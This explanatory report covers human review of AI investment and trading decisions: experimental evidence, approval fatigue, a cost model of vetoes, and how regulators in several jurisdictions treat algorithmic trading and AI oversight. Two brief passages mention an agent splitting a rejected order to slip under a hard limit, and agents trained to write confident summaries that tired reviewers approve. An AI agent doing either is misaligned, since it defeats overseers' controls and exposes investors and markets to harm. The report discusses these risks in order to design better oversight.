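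The person then needs a short, clear warning even more than the trader did, because they did not create the order. The number of warnings matters too. If an agent sends 1,000 baskets a day and 5% of them trigger a warning, someone has to decide on 50 baskets a day that they know little about.

An agent might also split a rejected basket into smaller ones that pass, so a hard limit should apply to the running total. The agent should have no access to the settings.

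It is easier to check an order against what a person intended when an AI agent places it. In 2022, the software had no record of the $58 million the trader intended, so it could not compare the order with that amount. A person usually gives an agent written instructions, so a separate program can check the order against them. If the agent calculates the amount from a client's request, the program has to repeat the calculation, preferably with prices from another source. If both use the same source, a missing price could make both calculations wrong.

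## Experiments on whether human review improves investment decisions

A reviewer who can veto trades improves results only if the losses they prevent exceed the profits they block plus the cost of their time. A single accident such as Citigroup's cannot show how well reviewers perform on average.

The experiments closest to this question gave the final say to bankers who recommended loans, to people managing their own savings, and to members of the public who supervised a simulated AI agent. None tested professional fund managers vetoing share trades that an AI made with real money.

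### Bankers with the final say

For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. Its predictions were correct for 73% of loans outside the training data.

In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans. They made their own recommendation, saw the AI's risk estimate, and then made a final recommendation, with a small payment for accuracy. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. Overall, the bankers were three percentage points less accurate than the AI alone. With so few bankers, this gap could easily be chance (p = 0.23), and the true effect could plausibly be anything from about eight points worse to two points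 better.

The bankers had a clearer effect on the customers. The researchers told 42 customers that their advice came from a banker working with AI, and 45 others that it came from AI alone. The first group followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often and earned about 45% more from their investments. Yet seven of ten recommendations proved right in each group. A later online experiment suggested that customers trusted the banker emotionally and did not expect better predictions.

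Human review therefore made the advice more persuasive but not more accurate. This helped customers because the advice was mostly good. Yang and colleagues warn that the trust that review creates could hurt customers if the AI were unreliable.

### Savers who decide for themselves

*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) studies a robo-adviser that a large French asset manager introduced for employee savings plans in 2017. The robo-adviser emails investors when their portfolios drift too far from their target, and they decide whether to follow its advice. Betterment's software, by contrast, rebalances portfolios by itself.

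The researchers compared these investors' returns with what automatic rebalancing would have earned them. Keeping the veto cost investors an average of about 0.025% a year, or less than €9 on the average balance of about €34,800. The study was not a randomised experiment, and it used account records from Amundi, Brière's employer.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 400 South Korean employees who had workplace pensions. Each divided a hypothetical balance among 11 products, saw a portfolio recommended by AI, and could then revise their own. Half saw an aggressive portfolio and half saw a cautious one.

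Of the participants, 81% made changes, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, typically about halfway. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. If one AI recommended putting 80% in risky products and another 40%, people's final allocations would differ by roughly 15 percentage points.

Following a recommendation only partway limits the harm if it is bad, but also loses some of the benefit if it is good. The recommendation people saw affected how much risk they took but had no detectable effect on their Sharpe ratios. Adding a short written rationale did not detectably change how closely they followed the advice. Firms should therefore not assume that an AI's explanation will help reviewers decide when to trust it.

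### Combining forecasts without a veto

Earlier work on share analysts was more encouraging. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared human analysts with an AI model. The analysts did better when institutional knowledge mattered, as with companies in financial distress, and the AI did better when there was a lot of public information.

The researchers then added the analysts' forecasts to the model's data. The combined model beat 57.8% of the analysts' forecasts and, in most years, the AI-only model, according to IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023). It also made far fewer extreme errors. But nobody in this study could veto the model's forecasts. The model learned from past data how much weight to give the analysts, whereas a reviewer has to judge case by case when to overrule the AI.

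*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. MIT Sloan reported that combinations were more successful when people outperformed the AI to begin with. The studies were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's models, and as AI improves, people outperform it at fewer tasks.

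*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) revisits this meta-analysis. It notes that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements has a good record, and argues that research on people who work with AI should pay more attention to how they learn. Learning is hard for investment reviewers because whether a trade makes money does not reliably show whether it was sensible.

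### Automation bias, approval fatigue and loss of skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper draws mostly on fields other than investing, such as aviation, medicine and software development. It gives good reasons to look for these problems at an asset manager, but no estimate of how large they would be there.

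Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A portfolio manager who would never have thought of buying a share may approve the purchase because the AI recommends it fluently. This can happen even with the first proposal of the day.

Approval fatigue sets in when people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what the user wants. If a reviewer at an investment firm approves 200 proposals in a row, that doesn't show that the AI no longer needs review.

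Over a longer period, an analyst who only reviews valuations may forget how to produce one. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: as a system takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice for the rare occasions when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they did not measure it. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, they may train agents to write confident summaries that tired people approve quickly. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions.

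### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also trust an AI too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake often preferred human judgement, even when the algorithm performed better.

Reviewers of trading systems have many opportunities to react this way, because even an excellent system might lose money on 45 of every 100 trades.

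Bianchi and Brière found that the French savers were significantly less likely to follow the robo-adviser during the market falls of late 2018 and early 2020. They may have lost faith in it or simply been afraid to buy shares.

The same reviewer could make both errors, approving everything during a calm year and then rejecting everything after one large loss. Still, earlier experiments found that people rely more on an algorithm when they keep some control over it. A veto may therefore be worth having if people would otherwise refuse to use a good system.

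### What a veto is worth

Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 trades. Fifty are bad and would lose $40,000 each, and 950 are good and would earn $2,000 each. Without review, the firm would lose $100,000 overall.

value of review = losses prevented − profits missed − cost of reviewing

An alert reviewer stops 60% of the bad trades, which prevents $1.2 million in losses, but also stops 10% of the good trades, which would have earned $190,000. The net gain is $1.01 million before subtracting the cost of the reviewer's time.

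If fatigue reduces the share of bad trades that reviewers stop to 10%, they prevent only $200,000 of losses, and the firm's net gain before paying for their time is $10,000. At ten minutes a trade and $150 an hour, reviewing all 1,000 trades costs $25,000, so the firm would be better off without the review.

The tired reviewer does no better than stopping trades at random, because they stop the same share of good and bad trades. They add $10,000 only because the average trade loses money, so making fewer trades helps. The table shows the results if the AI makes fewer mistakes but the profit on each good trade and the loss on each bad trade stay the same.

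| Bad trades in 1,000 | Result without review | Added by an alert reviewer | Added by a tired reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −$100,000 | $1,010,000 | $10,000 |
| 20 | $1,160,000 | $284,000 | −$116,000 |
| 5 | $1,790,000 | −$79,000 | −$179,000 |

Even the alert reviewer does harm if fewer than about eight trades in 1,000 are bad. The threshold is lower when bad trades cost more. If each of the five bad trades in the last row would lose $400,000, the alert reviewer would again add about $1 million.

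Algorithm aversion can be more expensive than fatigue. Suppose a reviewer still stops 60% of the bad trades but, after a frightening loss, also rejects half of the good ones. Review then adds only $250,000 if there are 50 bad trades, and costs the firm $500,000 if there are 20.

### How AI invests without review

A real system will resemble the top or the bottom of that table depending on how well it invests by itself. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews the public evidence through August 2026.

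In a direct test, Carlin and colleagues collected language models' share recommendations every day, before anyone knew how the shares would perform. The models favoured large, growing companies whose shares had recently risen. After adjusting for such characteristics, the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that the models' portfolios outperformed similar shares. The findings are preliminary, and the test used prompts like those of an ordinary investor, so a professional system might do better.

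Zhu and Cai also describe Chen and colleagues' study of hedge funds that use AI. These funds outperformed others at first, but their advantage shrank over time, even for early adopters. The study is weaker evidence about how well AI invests on its own, because people may have reviewed the funds' decisions.

Simulations are more common than live tests but often leave out important costs. Zhu and Cai cite an audit of 77 studies of trading agents. Only 19 let the agent choose trades and evaluated it as its decisions played out, and only one of these explicitly modelled trading costs.

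Few public records of AI trading real money have been audited, and Zhu and Cai conclude that none of the evidence establishes that any general AI method makes lasting profits after costs. They add that private firms may have better systems and data than they publish.

Human review can help when an AI earns no abnormal return, because wrongly rejecting its trades then costs little on average. But the reviewer must also be able to recognise bad trades. A reviewer can spot a purchase based on last year's accounts, for example, but not a trade that will lose money because of an unforeseeable lawsuit.

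### What a firm has to record

To calculate the value of its own reviews, a firm would have to log:

- every trade the AI proposed, including its size and the price at the time
- the reviewer's decision, their reason and how long they took
- the profit or loss on each approved trade, after costs
- the profit or loss each rejected trade would have made, after estimated costs

Firms can easily neglect to track how rejected trades would have performed, because those trades never appear in the accounts. Without this information, a firm can see the bad trades a reviewer approved but not the good ones the reviewer rejected. Staff can simulate each rejected trade for as long as the AI planned to hold it.

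The firm also has to define a bad trade before it knows the result. It can count clear mistakes, such as buying the wrong company, whether or not they made money. Poor judgement is harder to measure because the results of individual trades vary. If their standard deviation is $30,000, the average result of 100 rejected trades has a standard error of $3,000, which is more than the $2,000 profit on a good trade in the example. Reducing the standard error to $500 would take about 3,600 rejected trades.

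Review times and rejection rates provide a quicker warning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, which could mean that they are tired or that they have become more efficient. They also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to improve the numbers. For example, a reviewer could easily reject 10% of decisions just because their manager expects that rate.

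### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own opinion first, so that the AI's answer does not anchor them. The German bankers and the Korean savers both did this. But neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so neither shows how much recording an opinion first helped.

It could also encourage the opposite error, since research on advice shows that people tend to give their own first opinion too much weight. It takes time too, so a portfolio manager could do it for a few large purchases a week, but not for 1,000 trades.

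### Reviewing only some trades

Suppose a reviewer stays alert while carefully examining 200 of the 1,000 trades. If the firm picks the 200 at random, about ten will be bad, and the reviewer will add about $202,000, compared with the $10,000 that a tired reviewer adds by looking at all 1,000. If software can pick 200 trades that include 40 of the 50 bad ones, the reviewer will add about $928,000.

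Some experimental evidence supports saving people's attention. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, found that people made better decisions when an algorithm advised them only where its advice was likely to help than when it advised them every time. However, they tested advice rather than a veto.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants asked to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of these seven on average and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. They took about eight seconds per action.

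For another group, an AI model screened the actions and referred only ten to each person, including all seven unwanted ones. These people blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, almost as many, while reviewing far fewer requests. The result depends on the screening, because a person can't stop an action they never see. A bad share trade is also usually harder to recognise than an unrequested lounge pass.

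### Planting errors

A firm can also slip deliberate mistakes among the AI's proposals and count how many the reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using the results to decide when a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training.

Twenty planted errors would reliably distinguish the alert reviewer from the tired one. If the firm requires at least six catches, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would fail about once in 600 tests, and one who catches 10% would pass about once in 90. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the test will measure the wrong skill. The firm also needs a hard limit that keeps planted trades from reaching the market if the reviewer approves them.

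### Fewer and larger approvals

Asking people less often does not necessarily make them more careful. A third group in Yan's experiment set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the share of unwanted actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on each action individually.

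Participants in the group with rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most decisions off until later. They then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve or reject every action. Yan added participants to the group with rules after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is somewhat less reliable than a fully randomised one.

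Yan did not test combining several actions into one approval. Mitchell and colleagues recommend presenting related actions together, which would let a portfolio manager see that five small purchases add up to a large bet on one industry. But combining actions can hide a mistake, as it did when Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click. Man Group's committee also makes few, large decisions, but it has time to study each model before approving it.

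## EU guidance of 2026 and rules elsewhere on human control of automated trading

In the EU, a firm usually faces the same rules whether or not a person approves every trade that its AI proposes. An order counts as algorithmic trading if an algorithm has set its price, size or timing, even if a trader must approve it before it can go ahead.

ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, set out this reading in a supervisory briefing on 26 February (ESMA, 2026). The briefing draws on a review of firms' order checks that followed Citigroup's mistaken order in 2022, which set off a fall in Nordic share prices.

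The briefing is non-binding, and firms do not have to explain departures from it. But it interprets binding laws, and ESMA encourages the national regulators who enforce them to use it in their inspections. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, advises firms to treat the briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

### What counts as algorithmic trading

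MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines trading as algorithmic when a computer algorithm automatically determines "individual parameters of orders" with "limited or no human intervention". These parameters include whether to start an order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only choose the exchange, confirm orders or process completed trades.

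In ESMA's view, an order falls outside the definition of algorithmic trading only if a person determines all of its parameters. ESMA expects some firms to argue that a trader who checks and approves each order provides more than the "limited or no human intervention" in the definition. It disagrees, because the trader's approval does not change the fact that an algorithm chose the parameters.

Older EU rules support this reading. *MiFID II Algorithmic trading*, Dechert's 2017 guide for asset managers, says human intervention counts as limited if an automated system makes decisions at any stage from initiating an order to executing it, "according to pre-determined parameters". This seems to cover language models, even though a firm could argue that their decisions are not predetermined. ESMA's examples include strategies driven by machine learning, and it would be odd to exempt software for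 being less predictable.

ESMA (2016) confirmed that using even a simple algorithm, such as one that copies the prices on a trading venue, counts as algorithmic trading. But ESMA (2017) said that using a tool that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not count, provided that the execution is not algorithmic.

### A research note, a rebalancing list and a trading agent

| Example | What the software decides | What the person decides | Is it algorithmic trading? |
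|---|---|---|---|
| An AI research note recommends a company | Nothing about the order | Whether to buy, how much, when and at what price | No, if no algorithm executes the order |
| A program produces a rebalancing list | What to trade and how much | Whether to approve the list | Yes |
| An AI agent trades | Whether to trade, how much, when and at what price | The agent's limits, and perhaps whether to approve each trade | Yes |

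The portfolio manager who wants to buy 200,000 shares at about $50 is not using algorithmic trading if she gets the idea from an AI research note, chooses the size herself and has a trader agree the price with a broker by telephone. If the trader instead uses an execution algorithm to spread the purchase over three hours, this is algorithmic trading, because the algorithm decides the timing and size of each small order. ESMA (2022) confirmed that automatic management of an order is enough to meet the definition.

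The note alone could also go beyond pointing out an opportunity, for example by recommending buying 200,000 shares at up to $50.50. If the manager copies both numbers into the order, ESMA's reasoning suggests that the software has set them. ESMA does not explain how much thought a person must give to a number before it becomes their own decision.

The rebalancing list is a clearer case. A manager might strike out three of 120 proposed trades and approve the rest, but the program would still have chosen the quantities for the other 117. ESMA says rebalancing under preset rules qualifies if it is automated. Software like Betterment's would therefore count if an EU firm used it, even though a client could check its arithmetic by hand.

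How people execute the list may still affect the firm's duties. An early draft of the detailed rules, *RTS 6* (2015), would have exempted software from the testing requirements if it made only the investment decision and people executed its orders by non-automated means. The exemption would have applied if a manager telephoned all 117 orders to a broker, but not if the manager sent them to an execution algorithm with a click.

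The trading agent counts as algorithmic trading whether or not people approve its orders. An approval step may still prevent bad trades, but the firm cannot use it to avoid the rules. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, by another law firm, Macfarlanes, warns that even basic automated order processing could fall within the definition when people authorise the orders.

### What the rules require of the firm

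An investment firm that trades algorithmically has to notify its regulator, test its systems, monitor them as they trade and be able to cancel its unexecuted orders immediately. It also has to assess itself against RTS 6 every year. ESMA expects the risk function to lead this assessment, going through the rules article by article, and senior management to approve the result.

ESMA wants the yearly assessment to cover AI, although neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions it. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA infers that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. CMS points out that many AI tools may not be explainable. A language model can always write a reason for a trade, but that reason may not be what produced the trade. So a compliance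 officer would learn more from seeing how the model's orders change when the firm changes the model's inputs.

ESMA says traders may not get past a hard limit, which it calls a hard block, by splitting the order or finding a colleague who agrees with them. Someone must first review the limit itself, and risk and compliance staff must take part in any change. Soft warnings are only a strong recommendation. ESMA suggests making them take some effort to dismiss, such as re-entering the order's details. With that step in place, the Citigroup trader who dismissed 711 warnings with one click would have had to type the size of the basket again.

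Firms must also apply their size limits to both the whole order and the small orders an algorithm splits it into, and compare the running total of the small orders with the original. ESMA says this guards against an algorithm caught in a loop, which is what happened at Knight Capital.

### Retraining and other changes

A firm must test an algorithm again after every material change. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the rules. The firm must also approve each material change and record when it happened.

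ESMA lists changes after which it would be good practice to consider a new test:

- retraining or modifying a machine learning component
- changing the logic of a kill switch, a limit or an alert
- using the algorithm for new assets or on new exchanges
- replacing a data feed or an outside supplier

The word "consider" gives a firm some discretion. The firm might retrain a model on one more week of prices, find that the model's orders barely change, and conclude that the retraining was not a material change. But it would need evidence, and comparing the model's orders before and after retraining is already a kind of test.

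Small changes can also add up, and ESMA warns firms about this twice. If weekly retraining makes an agent's typical order 2% larger each time, the firm may not think any single week's change is worth testing, but after a year the orders are 2.8 times as large. A firm should therefore compare each new version with the last one it fully tested, not only with last week's.

Even a change meant to make a kill switch safer may need testing, because an error in the new logic could stay hidden until an emergency.

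### Algorithms from an outside supplier

ESMA says an investment firm that rents an algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules. An EU firm is responsible for the algorithm even if the supplier is outside the EU and has no EU authorisation.

ESMA therefore wants firms to keep an unconditional ability to monitor, suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent "or intervention". If a firm has a contractual right to stop the algorithm at any time but can only do so by telephoning the supplier's support desk, it still depends on the supplier to act. The firm needs a control of its own, such as a block at its gateway.

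The firm should also have access to the supplier's test records and the algorithm's performance data. This is harder with a general AI model that thousands of other businesses use. The model's provider may update it without warning, and a firm cannot approve or record a change it doesn't know about. A firm could ask for advance notice of updates or pay for a fixed version of the model. If it can get neither, it could run the same test cases every morning and hold back the agent's orders when the answers change.

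### How far the rules reach fund managers

The rules on algorithmic trading apply mainly to investment firms, a legal category that includes brokers and firms that trade with their own money. MiFID II exempts investment funds, pension funds and their managers. A company that runs a fund is therefore often outside these rules, even if an AI system chooses everything the fund buys.

The exemption has limits. AIMA, a hedge fund association, wrote in a guide published before MiFID II took effect in 2018 that a company managing part of a portfolio for another manager would probably need authorisation as an investment firm. Fund managers that also run separate accounts for individual clients must follow certain MiFID II requirements for those accounts. ESMA notes that an exempt company must still follow the main algorithmic trading rules if it is itself a member of an exchange.

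Many asset managers are not exchange members and reach the market through a broker. Some use direct electronic access, which lets a client send orders to the exchange under the broker's membership.

| Arrangement | Who has to comply with the algorithmic trading rules |
|---|---|
| A fund manager gives an order to a broker, which executes it with an algorithm | The broker |
| A fund manager that is not an investment firm trades through a broker's direct electronic access | The broker, which also answers for its client's trading |
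| An investment firm trades algorithmically through a broker's direct electronic access | Both |
| A fund manager trades algorithmically as a member of the exchange | The fund manager, despite its exemption |

The rules are less clear when a manager's AI decides how much to buy and a broker executes the order. ESMA (2016) said that a firm that only passes an order to another firm is not trading algorithmically, as long as it does nothing algorithmic itself. A manager whose AI sets the quantity seems to do more than pass on an order. In the 2026 briefing, ESMA wrote that if one company's algorithm generates an order and another company executes it, the executing company is responsible. CMS finds it unclear how this would work, or whether ESMA meant only outsourced trading. A broker can reject an order that is too large, but it can hardly test an AI system it has never seen.

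So a fund manager may be able to let an AI agent choose and size all of a fund's trades without RTS 6 requiring the manager to test the agent or have its own kill switch. EU fund laws still impose more general duties to manage risks and act in investors' interests. The broker's checks protect the market from absurd orders, but they do little to protect investors from a foolish investment of normal size.

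### The EU AI Act and its stop button

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that people be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

These requirements apply only to high-risk systems, and ESMA confirms that AI used in algorithmic trading is not currently one of them. *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or prices their life and health insurance as high-risk, but not AI that trades. The neural network that predicted loan defaults in the German savings bank experiment is much closer to these listed uses than an AI agent trading billions of euros of shares.

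The requirements do not yet apply, even to the systems on the list. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since August 2026, including a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. That duty could matter for a chatbot that takes investors' instructions.

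Trading could still be classed as high-risk, because the EU reviews its list of high-risk uses every year. CMS thinks ESMA mentioned this review deliberately, but that adding trading would go against regulators' recent preference for applying existing financial rules to AI.

A general-purpose agent might also count as high-risk because of what it could do besides trading. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 under which a multi-purpose AI system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly rules out the high-risk uses in all its documents and contracts. An assistant that could also screen job applicants might therefore need to meet the oversight requirements, even if an asset manager bought it only to trade. The guidelines are not final, and most providers could probably avoid this by limiting the uses they sell the agent for.

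The gap in the AI Act makes little practical difference to investment firms, since RTS 6 already requires monitoring and a way to cancel orders. It matters more for fund managers exempt from MiFID II, because neither law specifically requires that a person be able to stop their AI.

### What the UK regulator found

The UK has its own version of RTS 6, and ESMA's briefing does not apply there. In August 2025, the FCA published its review of ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The FCA studied each firm's latest self-assessment, then met the firms to look into particular areas.

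All ten firms had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market. Most had a clear definition of a material change, and some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small. Some also searched for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor. This search would be especially useful to a firm that often retrains its models.

The FCA also found that compliance staff at some firms did not know enough about the technology to challenge how the algorithms traded. Some firms' lists of algorithms did not record who was allowed to operate each one, which could delay someone who needs to stop it. Firms that used outside algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulations, and some did not understand well how the suppliers had developed the algorithms. ESMA's advice on suppliers would matter most for these firms.

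The FCA did not single out AI in its findings or create new requirements. The review is also limited evidence about asset managers, because a firm that trades its own money all day has far more reason to invest in these controls than one that sends a few hundred orders to brokers.

### The United States

In the US, a firm's duties depend mainly on what kind of firm it is. The market access rule requires a broker to keep control of its own financial limits, whether a person or a program created the order. An investment adviser cannot ask its clients to waive its duty of care and loyalty altogether. Both obligations apply whether or not a person approved the trade.

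FINRA, which oversees brokers, raises several concerns about AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, including agents that act without a person's validation and approval, agents that exceed their authority, and decisions that are hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. These suggestions are not new rules, so a broker can let some kinds of trade go ahead without approval, as long as it can supervise them in another way.

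The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on managing model risk excludes agentic AI. It covers how a bank should test a statistical model that forecasts returns, but not how to test an agent that acts on the forecast. Banks still have a general duty to operate safely, so the exclusion does not permit anything that was forbidden before. The guidance is not aimed at independent asset managers.

For now, the existing duties of brokers and advisers apply when agents trade for individual investors. House Democrats sent the SEC a letter about such agents in June 2026, but the letter does not change the law.

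### Hong Kong and Singapore

Hong Kong's securities regulator has gone further than ESMA on research and advice. In a November 2024 circular, it classed the use of generative AI language models to give clients investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk. It expects a person to check the output for accuracy before it reaches the client. An AI research note that falls outside the EU's trading rules can therefore still need human review in Hong Kong if a firm sends it to clients.

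Singapore's financial regulator proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would apply to all kinds of financial institution, including fund managers, and cover AI agents. Each firm would keep an inventory of its AI, judge how much harm each use could do, and set controls, including human oversight, to match. The guidelines would avoid the EU's gap for fund managers, but a firm that underestimated the harm could set controls that were too weak.

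### Who is liable when a person approved the trade

The firm answers to its regulator for a trade whether or not an employee approved it. ESMA states that firms cannot transfer this accountability to a supplier. Regulators can also act when no client has lost money. Citigroup's trader dismissed the warnings in 2022, but regulators blamed the firm's controls and fined the firm.

Whether the firm owes its client compensation depends on the contract, the country's law and how carefully the firm acted. Suppose a pension fund forbids its management company to buy tobacco shares. An AI system includes $1 million of them in a list of 120 trades, the portfolio manager approves the list, and the shares lose 40% of their value. The fund could normally claim the $400,000 from the management company for breaking the agreement, even though the mistake began with the AI.

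The management company might then claim against the software's supplier. If their contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fee of $60,000, the management company still bears $340,000. It will recover nothing if the supplier never promised that the software would apply the client's restrictions.

If the pension fund had allowed tobacco shares, it would usually bear the loss itself, provided the manager had taken reasonable care. Investors accept that careful decisions can lose money, whether the idea came from a person or an AI system.

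The approval record can help either side. A note that the manager checked the company's debts and reduced the purchase would be good evidence of care. But if the log shows that they approved all 120 trades in four minutes, or two seconds each, it would help the client argue that nobody really reviewed them.

The employee who clicked "approve" seldom has to compensate the client, but may face discipline or lose their job. In the UK, regulators can also hold a senior manager personally responsible for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. That gives the head of a trading desk a reason to ask whether its reviewers have enough time, since the regulator may later ask whether they did.

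The position is different when the trade is approved by the customer, who generally bears the investment losses, as under Robinhood's terms. The broker must still carry out the trade the customer approved.
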